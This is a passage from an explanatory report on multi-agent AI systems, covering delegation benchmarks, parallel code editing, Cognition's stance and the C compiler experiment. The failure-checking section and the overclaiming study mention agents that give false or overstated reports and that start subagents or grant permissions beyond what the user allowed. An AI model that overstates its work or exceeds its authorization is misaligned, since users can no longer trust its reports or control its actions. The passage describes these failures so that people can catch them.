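In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model to delegate and published their method. The model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. The main agent has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and each subagent has one of 64,000. Both can search, open pages and run code, but only the main agent can start subagents.

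Under the harness's instructions, the main agent must hand off any search that would take many turns. Each brief must include the known facts and the reason the subtask matters. Subagents must attach a source link to every important conclusion, so the citations exist before the main agent starts writing. Anthropic's system instead looked for citations at the end. Only the main agent decides which hypothesis to pursue and when to stop.

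To create training data, Lan and colleagues had models answer research questions in this harness and kept the main agent's runs that ended in a correct answer. In some of these runs they paired a strong main agent with weaker subagents, because unreliable reports force the main agent to plan more carefully and check more. They then trained their model to imitate the runs they kept.

| Set-up | BrowseComp score |
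|---|---|
| Base model, working alone | 43.4% |
| Base model in the new harness | Never delegates, so about the same |
| SearchSwarm with subagents switched off (200 questions) | 52.0% |
| SearchSwarm with subagents | 68.1% |

The third row shows that the training also made the model a better researcher on its own, since the base model scored 43.5% on the same 200 questions. That leaves roughly 16 of the 25 points for the subagents. But the model had to finish in a single 128,000-token window with no compaction when it worked alone, while subagents gave it another 64,000 tokens for every subtask. This comparison therefore also combines the effects of delegation and a larger token budget.

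A better test is the comparison with MiroThinker-1.7-mini, the closest rival of the same size. That model scored 67.9%, only 0.2 points less, with a different way of managing its context. Lan and colleagues describe their subagents as a form of context management for a single model. Because the two models were trained differently, their similar scores don't show which method is better, but they fit the earlier finding that subagents are one of several ways to keep a context clean.

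Lan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that they hadn't trained, on 200 BrowseComp questions, and found that instructions improved its score more than a tool for starting subagents did. It scored 47.7% in an ordinary research harness and 50.0% with the tool added, a gain of about five questions that could easily be chance. With the full set of instructions on delegating, briefing and citing, it scored 57.7%.

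Over 70% of the tool calls that SearchSwarm's main agent made on BrowseComp started subagents. It used its other tools largely for checking. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, it opened web pages more than twice as often as it ran searches, because it tended to follow the links in its subagents' reports. SearchSwarm also kept citing sources in long written answers, although its training data included no such answers. On four benchmarks of these answers, it averaged 64.2, compared with 50.0 for the base model and 64.9 for OpenAI's deep research.

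### When one fact leads to the next

Subagents can do much less in parallel when each step of a question depends on the previous answer. To find the population of the city where a film's director went to school, an agent has to identify the director, then the school, then the city, and then look up the population. Researchers call this a multi-hop question. Four subagents can't each take one hop at the same time, because three of them would have to wait for earlier answers.

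Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five kinds of team on two sets of such questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue. They gave both sides the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. A team had to divide this allowance among its members. These are the average accuracies across four models and both sets of questions:

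| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Workers in sequence, each taking one step | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel workers on separate subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel workers with different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Two debaters who criticise each other | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent attempts, then a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

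One hundred tokens is too few for any design to reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. At 10,000 tokens, three of the team designs had almost caught up, but the design most like a research assistant, with parallel workers on separate subtasks, was still behind. There were exceptions with some models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, for example, the debaters scored 44.4% and the single agent scored 41.3%.

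Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that members of a team send each other. Because they write *M* from *C*, the messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any:

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

*I*(*Y*;*C*) measures how much *C* reveals about *Y*. A perfect reader of *C* therefore does at least as well as a perfect reader of *M*.

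The argument assumes that the team works from material the single agent already has. A research subagent reports on pages the main agent has never opened, so its report adds information. The theorem then favours a single agent only if that agent has also read all those pages and can use every one of them, which for the board members means all 520,000 tokens.

Real models don't use their context perfectly, and Tran and Kiela tested what happens when they use it less well. They replaced part of the text with random words and gave the model, Qwen3-30B, 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent did better with 30% of the text replaced, but the workers in sequence did better with 70% replaced. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what a web search returns, the single agent's lead shrank but never disappeared.

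Their error analysis shows how a team goes wrong on questions that require linking several facts. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124, and only the workers in sequence were right on 72. In both sets of questions, the workers considered about twice as many names and places as the single agent did. This sometimes turned up an answer the single agent missed, but more often the workers drifted away from the question.

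None of these agents could search the web or use any other tool, so the results are good evidence about dividing up reasoning but not about whether several agents can gather material better than one.

### The same teams on different tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents that did have tools. They ran nine models on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team. In the "centralised" design, which most products use, a main agent directs subagents that don't talk to each other. "Decentralised" agents debate as equals, and "hybrid" teams combine the two designs. "Independent" agents work separately, and the system joins their answers.

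| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1%, centralised |
| Web search (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7%, decentralised |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4%, decentralised |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1%, hybrid |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0%, independent |
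| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6%, hybrid |

The centralised team performed 80.8% better than the single agent in financial analysis and 50.3% worse in planning. Kim and colleagues rated the two benchmarks almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

Records of individual runs show why dividing the work helped in some tasks and not in others. In one finance task about a merger, the single agent read news and then company filings, but didn't cover enough material. The centralised team gave one subagent the news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effect on operations, and the main agent combined their findings. In one Minecraft task, the single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that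 all the agents could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

The web-search results also show how much the merging step matters. Independent agents scored 35% below the single agent, while centralised agents matched it. Both designs search in parallel, but in the independent design no agent compares the findings before they go into the answer.

Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total step limit as a single agent, so each team member got fewer steps. This doesn't guarantee equal token use, and they put the overhead of the centralised design at 285%, which means it used almost four times as many tokens as the single agent. The finance result is still stronger evidence for teams than Anthropic's 90.2%, because the single agent could take as many steps as the whole team.

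The paper also suggests as a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is shaky because Kim and colleagues calculate it from an estimated effect of team size that they could not distinguish from zero. The single agent was also below 45% on three of their benchmarks, and the centralised team helped on only one of them. Whether the task divides into separate parts is a better guide to whether extra agents will help. The samples were also small, with 50 to 100 tasks per configuration on four benchmarks and only 20 on the two for software and command-line work.

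### Breadth, dependence and budget

These studies conflict much less once we separate how wide a question is from how long its chains are. Let *W* be the total number of steps in a task, and *L* the number in its longest chain, where each step needs the result of the one before. Even with unlimited subagents and free handovers, working in parallel can make the task faster by a factor of at most

$$\frac{W}{L}$$

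The board question takes one step to find the list, 325 to look up the companies and one to merge the results, so *W* is 327. With a subagent for every company, the longest chain is seven steps and the speedup limit is about 47. With five subagents, each does 65 steps and the job takes as long as 67 steps, making it 4.9 times as fast as with a single agent. A four-hop question with five steps per hop has 20 steps, all in one chain, so the limit is 1 and any handover makes the team slower than a single agent.

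Budget is the third factor:

| Comparison | Can the parts be done separately? | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal evaluation | Often | Team probably used almost four times the tokens | Team 90.2% better |
| Kim and colleagues, finance | Yes | Same maximum number of steps | Centralised team 80.8% better |
| Kim and colleagues, web search | Partly | Same maximum number of steps | Centralised team level |
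| SearchSwarm on BrowseComp | Partly | Extra context for every subagent | 68.1%, against 52.0% alone |
| Tran and Kiela | Hardly | Same limit on thinking tokens | Single agent level or ahead |

The finance result shows that working in parallel can help even without extra steps. In web search, the budget seems to matter more. BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus contain similar questions, but the centralised team gained nothing under a shared step limit, while SearchSwarm gained about 16 points when each subagent brought extra context. The models and harnesses differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. The section "What subagents cost" compares the prices.

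Many real questions need a broad search in one part and a deep search in another. *WebSwarm* (2026) presents a system that chooses a search mode for each subtask. A simple lookup gets a single focused search. When the system collects the members of a set, it balances completeness against false entries. When it fills in details about many known items, it can spread the work over several agents. To identify something unknown from several clues, it alternates between searching and checking, because each search depends on what the last check ruled out. Subtasks can contain further subtasks in other modes.

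Suppose the user asks which board members previously ran a company that later went bankrupt. The search for one director doesn't depend on the search for another, so different subagents can take different directors. But the steps within each search must happen in order, from the person to the earlier company to what happened to it. One subagent should do all of these steps, so that the director's name and the dates it finds stay in the same context.

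## Dividing code changes among several agents

Two subagents can read the same files without interfering with each other. Editing is harder to divide because every edit has to fit with all the others. If two agents rewrite the same lines, Git reports a conflict when someone merges their work, but it doesn't detect edits to different lines that are based on conflicting ideas.

Suppose one subagent in the login example changes the settings file from minutes to seconds, so that `session_lifetime` becomes 900 instead of 15, and updates the login code to match. Another subagent, which read the settings file before this change, adds a notice to the account page showing how long a login lasts. Its code treats the number as minutes. Each subagent's tests pass in its own copy, and Git merges the changes without a conflict because they are in different files. The account page then shows that a login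 lasts 900 minutes instead of 15.

Research subagents can also contradict each other, but the main agent sees both reports and can look again. When subagents divide code changes, the contradiction is in the program itself and may remain there until someone tests the combined code.

*AgentRoom* (2026) describes a workspace in which several agents edit the same files at once and all end up with the same text. With only this synchronization, the agents agreed "on bytes but not on intent", and agents that worked at the same time without coordination did worse than a single agent. Sending messages doesn't always solve the problem. *AECP* (2026) lists three causes of failure from CooperBench, a benchmark for coding agents with separate contexts. An agent may ignore its partner's stated plans, fail to make a change it promised, or never share a fact that a joint decision depends on.

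### Cognition's argument against parallel writers

Walden Yan, co-founder and chief product officer of Cognition, made the best-known case against dividing such work in the June 2025 essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". It rests on three premises:

1. Every action carries decisions that the agent doesn't state. An agent that writes a function also chooses its names, its style and what happens when the input is wrong.
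2. Agents with separate contexts can't see each other's decisions.
3. When the decisions conflict, the combined result suffers.

Yan concluded that running several agents in collaboration "only results in fragile systems", in a passage quoted by Antonelli (2025), in *Context Engineering*.

*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), a write-up of a talk with Yan, gives the example of subagents building a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and another builds the bird. The first might produce scenery that looks like Mario's world and the second a bird from some other game, even though each roughly followed its instructions.

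Yan recommends giving both subagents the main agent's whole history, including the user's messages and every file it has read, but doesn't think this is enough. The history would identify the game the user wants, but it wouldn't include the choices each subagent makes while they work in parallel. The subagents may still use different drawing styles or write the same function twice.

Yan proposes working in sequence, so that the agent building the bird can see the finished background. This makes the conversation longer, and it eventually outgrows the context window. Cognition therefore trained a separate model to compress the history and keep the important decisions. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, points out that a compressing model is a second agent, so Yan's objection is really to agents that act in parallel.

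The third premise is the weakest. Some conflicting decisions do no harm, such as two ways of naming variables, and tests can catch others. Some jobs also leave few decisions to share, such as replacing the same icon on fifty pages once someone has chosen the new one. Yan allowed one exception, for subagents that only read, and cited Claude Code and OpenCode as products that limited theirs to such tasks. Even read-only subagents can return conflicting information, which the main agent must resolve without having seen the files.

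### Replies from builders of multi-agent systems

Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents* answers with a benchmark result from the company's multi-agent system, AutoPM, which scored 72% on SWE-Lancer Diamond, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. Cosine, which sells coding agents, credits the score to delegating and working in parallel. The result shows that a team of agents can produce working code, but showing whether the team helped would require a comparison with a single agent using the same model and budget. Cosine also cites Anthropic's research system, which is weaker evidence for dividing code changes because its subagents mostly read.

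Osmani, in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, gives more general reasons for dividing the work: a large codebase overwhelms one context window, an agent that handles only the database will write better database code than a generalist, and agents with a shared task list can resolve their dependencies. Osmani claims that three focused agents consistently outperform one generalist working three times as long. This is the right comparison because it holds total working time equal, but the studies below only partly support the claim.

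Both sides expected collaboration to improve as models did. Yan argued that good teamwork requires an agent to keep track of what the other agents know, which models in 2025 did badly. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that developers would train models for such teamwork instead of relying on elaborate prompts. Moonshot AI has since trained models this way for research tasks.

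### What Cognition changed in 2026

Cognition (2026) announced a revised position on 22 April 2026, ten months after the essay. Yan writes on the Cognition blog that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes the changes while others add judgement. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes three arrangements that Cognition uses in Devin.

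The simplest arrangement is a reviewer with a clean context. Devin writes a change and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change. A separate agent starts with only the changed lines and reads whatever other code it needs. This reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, and 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security holes.

Cognition withholds the conversation partly to avoid context rot in the reviewer. Without the user's instructions, the reviewer can also question what the user requested, such as an insecure design. But the missing instructions also lead it to raise objections the user doesn't want, so the writing agent filters the findings against those instructions before acting on them. Otherwise the two agents could get stuck in a loop or start work nobody requested.

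These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't include the bugs the reviewer missed or its false alarms. They are still evidence against Willison's view that an agent with enough tokens left can review its own work perfectly well, because Devin had submitted the code without fixing the bugs the reviewer found.

In the second arrangement, which Cognition calls the "smart friend", a small, fast model does the work and can consult a stronger one on hard points. Usually the stronger model delegates to the weaker one. Cognition first paired its own SWE-1.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but SWE-1.5 often couldn't identify when it needed help or what to ask. Fixes included requiring at least one consultation per task and always sending certain problems, such as merge conflicts, to the stronger model. Passing on the whole conversation with a broad question like "what should I do?" also worked better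 than asking something narrow. If the small model had never opened an important file, the stronger model's best answer was to tell it to read the file and ask again.

Cognition still judged SWE-1.5 not good enough for this role. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better but did not fully satisfy the company. The arrangement worked best between two frontier models, Claude and GPT, where the choice depended on which was better at a given job, such as debugging or writing tests. Pairing frontier models improves the code but gives up most of the hoped-for saving.

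In the third arrangement, a manager agent splits a large job among other agents. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (Cognition, 2026) describes a main Devin that gives each piece to another full Devin on its own virtual machine, follows their progress and resolves any conflicts. The suggested jobs include moving a website from one icon library to another and updating old components in independent batches. Each managed Devin runs tests before reporting back. The manager can also read their full histories, which most products don't let a main agent do.

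Several managed Devins write at once here, which seems to contradict the April rule unless the rule means that each piece of code has one writer. The examples all divide into pieces that hardly interact. ZenML says it is an open problem how one managed agent can pass on a discovery that should change the others' work. Cognition dismisses free-form swarms, in which agents negotiate with each other, as mostly a distraction.

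### Preparing and merging parallel edits

A team that wants parallel edits anyway can remove many of the hidden decisions in advance. In the earlier example, the work is to switch all durations to seconds and add the notice to the account page. Before starting any subagent, the main agent gives every file one owner:

| Owner | Files |
|---|---|
| Main agent | `config/settings.toml` and `src/config/durations.ts` |
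| Subagent A | Everything in `src/auth/` |
| Subagent B | The account page |

Only the agent that owns a file may edit it. If a subagent finds a bug in login code that another agent owns, it describes the bug in its report. The main agent should own files that many parts of a program use, such as lists of dependencies.

The main agent then fixes the interface, the part of the code through which the other parts communicate. It switches the settings file to seconds and writes a placeholder for the one function that everyone will use to read a duration:

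```typescript
// Returns the setting's value in milliseconds.
export function duration(name: string): number {
  throw new Error("not written yet");
}
```

The comment removes the ambiguity that caused the clash. Subagents A and B both call `duration("session_lifetime")` and get milliseconds, so neither needs to know which unit the settings file uses. The main agent commits this file before the subagents start, and each subagent's worktree starts from that commit.

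While the subagents work, the main agent completes the function. It then merges their changes one at a time and runs all the tests after each merge, so that a new failure can be traced to the latest change. If a change conflicts with one already merged, the subagent that wrote the later change updates its worktree and resolves the conflict, since its context includes the purpose of its code.

The last step is to test the combined program with inputs that no agent used while writing the code. An agent's own tests tend to contain its assumptions. Here the main agent could set the lifetime to seven minutes, log in, and compare the time on the account page with the moment the server rejects the login. That test passes only if the two subagents' code agrees.

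### Grouping files that depend on each other

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, turned file ownership into an optimisation problem. Their system, Co-Coder, first has a model write a blueprint that lists every file, the functions it will define and the files it will import. It then looks for the division of files among agents, *P*, with the lowest combined cost:

$$T(P) = W(P) + \alpha\, C(P)$$

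*W*(*P*) is the length of the longest chain of work that must happen in order. *C*(*P*) is the total strength of the dependencies between files that belong to different agents, and *α* sets their weight. Giving each file its own agent keeps *W* low and *C* high, while giving everything to one agent does the opposite. Moving a file to a separate agent helps only if it shortens the chain by more than it adds in communication.

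Co-Coder gives files that many others use, such as shared constants, an agent to themselves so that they don't delay any group. It assigns files that combine many others to a single agent near the end, and groups the rest by how closely they depend on each other. An agent can start a file as soon as the files it depends on are finished. If tests fail, Co-Coder sends them back to the agent that owns the file responsible.

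The test covered 28 Python projects, with three runs each. All the systems ran on GPT-5 mini and received the same kind of blueprint:

| Set-up | Small projects: tests passed | Time | Cost | Larger projects: tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | 800 s | $0.25 | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7% | 806 s | $0.36 | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
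| Claude Code agent teams | 54.1% | 536 s | $0.23 | 16.3% | 680 s | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 442 s | $0.18 | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

Assigning one agent to each file follows the rule of single ownership, but it cost 44% to 60% more than using a single agent and barely improved the code. Agents working at the same time wrote files that didn't fit together, then had to redo them. So it also matters which files go to the same agent. Co-Coder's advantage grew with the number of dependencies per file. On the simulation library SimPy, its code passed 58 of 149 tests, compared with about 10 for the single agent.

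The result for agent teams is weak evidence about Claude Code as people use it, because it ran on another company's small model. On the project TinyDB, the published average and spread imply that one run passed 202 of 204 tests, well above Co-Coder's average of about 126, and the other two passed none. Co-Coder's lead over the single agent is better evidence, although it reflects grouping, scheduling and repair together, and a stronger model would have left less room for improvement. If almost every file depends on every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and the work becomes sequential again.

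### Separate worktrees and a manager that merges

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested a manager agent that works much like the main agent in the example above. It maps the dependencies, adds placeholders where needed, and assigns tasks to engineer agents in separate worktrees. Each engineer tests its work before submitting it and resolves its own merge conflicts. The benchmarks were Commit0-Lite, in which agents write Python libraries from scratch, and PaperBench, in which they reproduce the code of research papers.

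| Model and benchmark | Score: one agent | Score: team | Time, team vs one agent | Cost, team vs one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, PaperBench | 57.2% | 63.3% | 1.2 times | 2.0 times |
| MiniMax 2.5, PaperBench | 10.5% | 36.1% | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| GLM 4.7, PaperBench | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 59.1% | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
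| MiniMax 2.5, Commit0-Lite | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |
| GLM 4.7, Commit0-Lite | 42.9% | 46.5% | 1.6 times | 2.9 times |

The gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points highlighted in the paper's summary are both for MiniMax; the other two models gained between 4 and 7 points. Although their engineers worked in parallel, all the teams took longer than the single agent because changes were merged one at a time and each had to pass its tests. Yang and colleagues left testing out of their timings, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

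Geng and Neubig also raised the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200, and its scores hardly changed. With Sonnet, the single agent stopped after an average of 67 steps on PaperBench and 85 on Commit0-Lite, compared with 168 and 313 for the teams. It rarely needed the higher limit, so the result doesn't prove that extra work by one agent is useless.

Separate worktrees clearly improved the results. When the engineers shared one workspace and were only told to stay out of each other's files, Sonnet's team scored 55.5% on PaperBench, slightly below the single agent. On Commit0-Lite, where the files and their dependencies were known from the start, the team scored 56.1% in a shared workspace, which was better than one agent but 3 points below the score with separate worktrees.

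On Commit0-Lite, scores rose when the team grew from two engineers to four, but fell with eight. Which files the engineers worked on could matter more than how many engineers there were. In one run on the library minitorch, the manager never assigned `autodiff.py`, which much of the library depends on, and the team passed 8.7% of the tests. In another run, an engineer owned that file and the team passed 34.3%. The single agent left the file half finished and passed 17.4%.

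On eight of the libraries, Geng and Neubig also tested having the manager review every round before merging. The team passed 60.2% of the tests, compared with 55.1% when engineers checked only their own work, but took 64% longer.

### Ten ways to organise a team

Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, kept the models and tasks the same and changed how the team worked. The tasks were ten web applications from a university course, such as a messaging service and an online shop. After each of three rounds, an automatic grader tried out the application and sent back a list of faults. These are averages for the three models that built all ten applications, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2:

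| How the team works | Score after round 3 | Minutes to the best round |
|---|---|---|
| Agents swap roles each round | 82.4 | 145 |
| A tester sets acceptance targets before coding starts | 82.3 | 142 |
| Two teams compete and the better version wins | 81.3 | 159 |
| Architect, back end, front end and tester work in turn | 80.9 | 145 |
| Each agent owns a complete feature | 80.2 | 131 |
| A project manager oversees the work | 79.6 | 148 |
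| Agents claim tasks freely | 77.4 | 137 |
| Agents split the front end and back end | 75.3 | 149 |
| Some agents try to break the others' work | 73.5 | 138 |
| Agents propose changes and review them afterwards | 70.4 | 138 |

The fourth row is an almost sequential design that Ren and colleagues included as a control. It scored within two points of the best design, and the fastest parallel design was only 14 minutes faster. None of the ten was a single agent, so the study can't show whether using a team was worthwhile. Most combinations also ran only once, so gaps of a few points could be chance.

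The comparison between features and layers is more useful, because splitting by feature worked better for all three models. An agent that owns a feature writes its database code, server code and page. When agents own layers, a feature such as approving a new user is divided among several agents, and none is responsible for the whole. On the asset-management application, teams split by layer scored 57.2 and teams split by feature scored 82.4. In the login example, this would be a reason to let one subagent handle the account notice from the server to the page.

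Setting acceptance targets early helped for a similar reason. The agents shared a definition of success before they made their own choices. Reviewing changes only after agents had written them worked worst. This is compatible with Cognition's success with a clean reviewer, because Devin's reviewer checks one writer's work, while these reviewers had to reconcile the work of several.

The team's design seems to matter less for some stronger models. On the messaging application, DeepSeek V4 Pro's best scores ranged from 43 to 90 depending on the design, while GPT-5.5's ranged only from 86 to 96. Claude Opus 4.8's best scores still ranged from 72 to 97.

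Repairs could also undo earlier work. In one project-manager run on the messaging application, the third round fixed profile editing but broke user search, friend requests and message sending, and the score fell from 80.9 to 66.0. A team that tested only profile editing would have missed these failures.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In the largest of these experiments, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked without a manager for two weeks to write a C compiler in Rust. Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which the company published in February 2026. He reported that it used nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and could compile a working Linux kernel.

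In what Carlini called an agent team, each agent ran in its own container with its own copy of the code, and when a session ended, a script started a new one with the same standing instructions. There were no subagents, and no main agent wrote briefs or read reports. The set-up also lacked the messaging of Claude Code's later feature of the same name, so the agents coordinated through the shared repository. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another. Agents merged their own changes and generally resolved the conflicts, which were frequent.

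Splitting the work among 16 agents helped as long as hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, because each agent could take a different test. The extra agents didn't help with compiling the Linux kernel, because that was a single large task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel ran, the bug wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. Halving the selection each time would find one faulty file among 1,024 in ten attempts. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with Claude's compiler, and finding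 those required a further search for pairs.

The agents did duplicate work, as Yan feared, and Carlini had one agent do nothing but merge code that others had written twice. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones until Carlini added stricter automatic tests. The finished compiler relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC compiled with all its optimisation switched off. Lattner (2026), who created the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the compiler in *The Claude C Compiler*. In a passage that Willison quotes, Lattner calls it a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce.

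Few projects have a reference as exact as GCC, which gives the right behaviour for almost any input. A team rewriting an existing program comes closest, because it can replace one part at a time and compare the results with the old version's. For a new product, someone first has to specify the correct behaviour, and sixteen agents can't do that in parallel.

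## How delegated work fails, and how to check a report

Delegated work can fail before a subagent starts, while it works, or after it has reported. These are the main failures, in the order they occur:

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The main agent doesn't delegate a task it should | Logs and files fill the main conversation | Ask for a subagent explicitly |
| It picks the wrong subagent | The report answers a different question, or the subagent lacked a tool it needed | Name the right subagent and make its description more specific |
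| The brief leaves out context | The subagent objects to something the user has already settled | Add the decision to the brief or a project file and start again |
| Agents duplicate work | The same files or searches appear in several transcripts | Give each subagent its own part, and send follow-ups to the one that has read the material |
| The run stops early | Claude Code marks the report as partial or the run as failed | Resume the subagent and ask what is left |
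| The report is false or overstated | It contains "all" or "done" without a list or a location | Check its claims against files, tests and the transcript |
| The main agent misuses a sound report | The final answer is more certain than the report, or omits a warning in it | Read the report next to the answer |

### Too little delegation, and too much

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, tested how well models decide what to delegate. They used 166 office tasks that need many tools, such as turning course records into a spreadsheet and a presentation. They wrote an ideal delegation plan for each task. The plans used subagents for 89 tasks and only the main agent for the other 77, where it was efficient enough alone. Eight models did the tasks in a harness based on Kimi Code, both as single agents and with the option to start specialised subagents.

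In the table, "missed" is the share of the 89 tasks in which the main agent started no subagent, and "needless" is the share of the 77 in which it started one. "Match" measures how well the delegated jobs fit the ideal plan. The last column compares success across all 166 tasks with the single agent's.

| Model | Missed | Needless | Match | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | +10.2 points |
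| Qwen 3.8 Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 47.6% | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | +4.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 37.0% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | −21.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol missed the fewest opportunities and lost the most, because it delegated almost everything. Ding and colleagues combine the match *F* with the benefit of delegation in one score:

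$$\text{MSQ} = F \times \frac{U_p + U_e + U_c}{3}$$

The three *U* values compare success, steps and cost with the single agent's, and 50% means no difference. GLM-5.3 has the best score, 24.6%. Kimi K3 was the only model that improved on success, steps and cost at once, but it ranks fourth because it often departed from the ideal plan.

There is reason to doubt the ideal plans. Ding and colleagues wrote them to allow as much parallel work as possible and to keep exploration out of the main context, so a "missed" delegation isn't always a mistake. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved about as many tasks with the plans as it did alone. By their efficiency and cost scores, it took 13% fewer steps with the plans, counting only the slowest subagent in each parallel group, but cost about 3.2 times as much. In 305 of the 625 cases that favoured the set-up with subagents, the main agent delegated nothing and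 had found a better way to do the task itself.

Descriptions of the available subagents strongly affect both missed opportunities to delegate and needless delegation. With three general types, DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 52.8% of opportunities and delegated needlessly in 9.0% of the other tasks. With seven specialised types, it missed far fewer opportunities but delegated needlessly more than half the time. A team that adds specialists to encourage delegation should expect some needless delegation.

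Sometimes the harness discourages delegation. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents long file reviews and let them choose whether to use subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and Opus 5 in none. The paper cites a bug report from July, according to which Claude Code told Opus 5, and no other model, not to start subagents unless the user asked. In a second experiment, the prompt required subagents and all 600 runs started at least one, so explicitly requesting them is a dependable remedy.

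Delegating too much can also exceed what the user authorized. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts it as a failure when an agent starts more subagents than the user allowed, or gives a subagent tools or permissions the user didn't grant.

### Wrong subagents, missing context and repeated work

Even GLM-5.3, which matched the ideal plan most closely in MS-Eval, often delegated the wrong jobs. Only 46% of the jobs it delegated were in that plan, and they covered 57% of it. Some subagents in the study lacked the right tools or strayed from the task's requirements.

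In Claude Code, the main agent chooses a subagent by its description, so it may pick the wrong one when two reviewers have similar descriptions. Anthropic recommends descriptions that clearly match only one subagent. If the subagent belongs to a plugin, the command `claude plugin eval` can test how reliably the main agent picks it by running sample prompts with and without the plugin.

Subagents that lack context tend to object confidently to correct work. *Jas* (2026), a developer's account of building a drawing program with Claude Code, describes a subagent that reported a bug at line 110 of a Swift file. The line used a type of variable that is right if another file creates the object and passes it in, as happened here, but wrong if the file creates the object itself. The suggested correction would have broken working code. Subagents made this mistake repeatedly, so the developer saved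 an instruction for the main agent to find where the program creates the object before acting on such a report.

A brief can also omit, change or broaden a constraint that the main agent knows, which *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls scope distortion. If the user asks for corrections only in the settings file and the brief asks for corrections to "the settings", the subagent may edit code elsewhere while still following the brief. A list of changed files shows any edits outside the permitted files.

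Repeated work is easier to spot in transcripts than in reports. In one MS-Eval task, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated five times, to one subagent at a time, and had to bring back a researcher it had already used. The task took 18 more steps than it took a single agent. In another task, DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly sent five researchers to read about five topics, then started a sixth subagent to write the document. The writer took 70 steps, while a single agent had done the whole task in 51.

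### Runs that stop early

When a subagent reaches its turn limit, Claude Code marks its report "partial" but doesn't identify what is missing. To find out, the main agent has to resume the subagent and ask, or compare the report with the brief.

A usage limit or a repeated server error can also end a run, and the main agent then receives different information depending on how the subagent was running:

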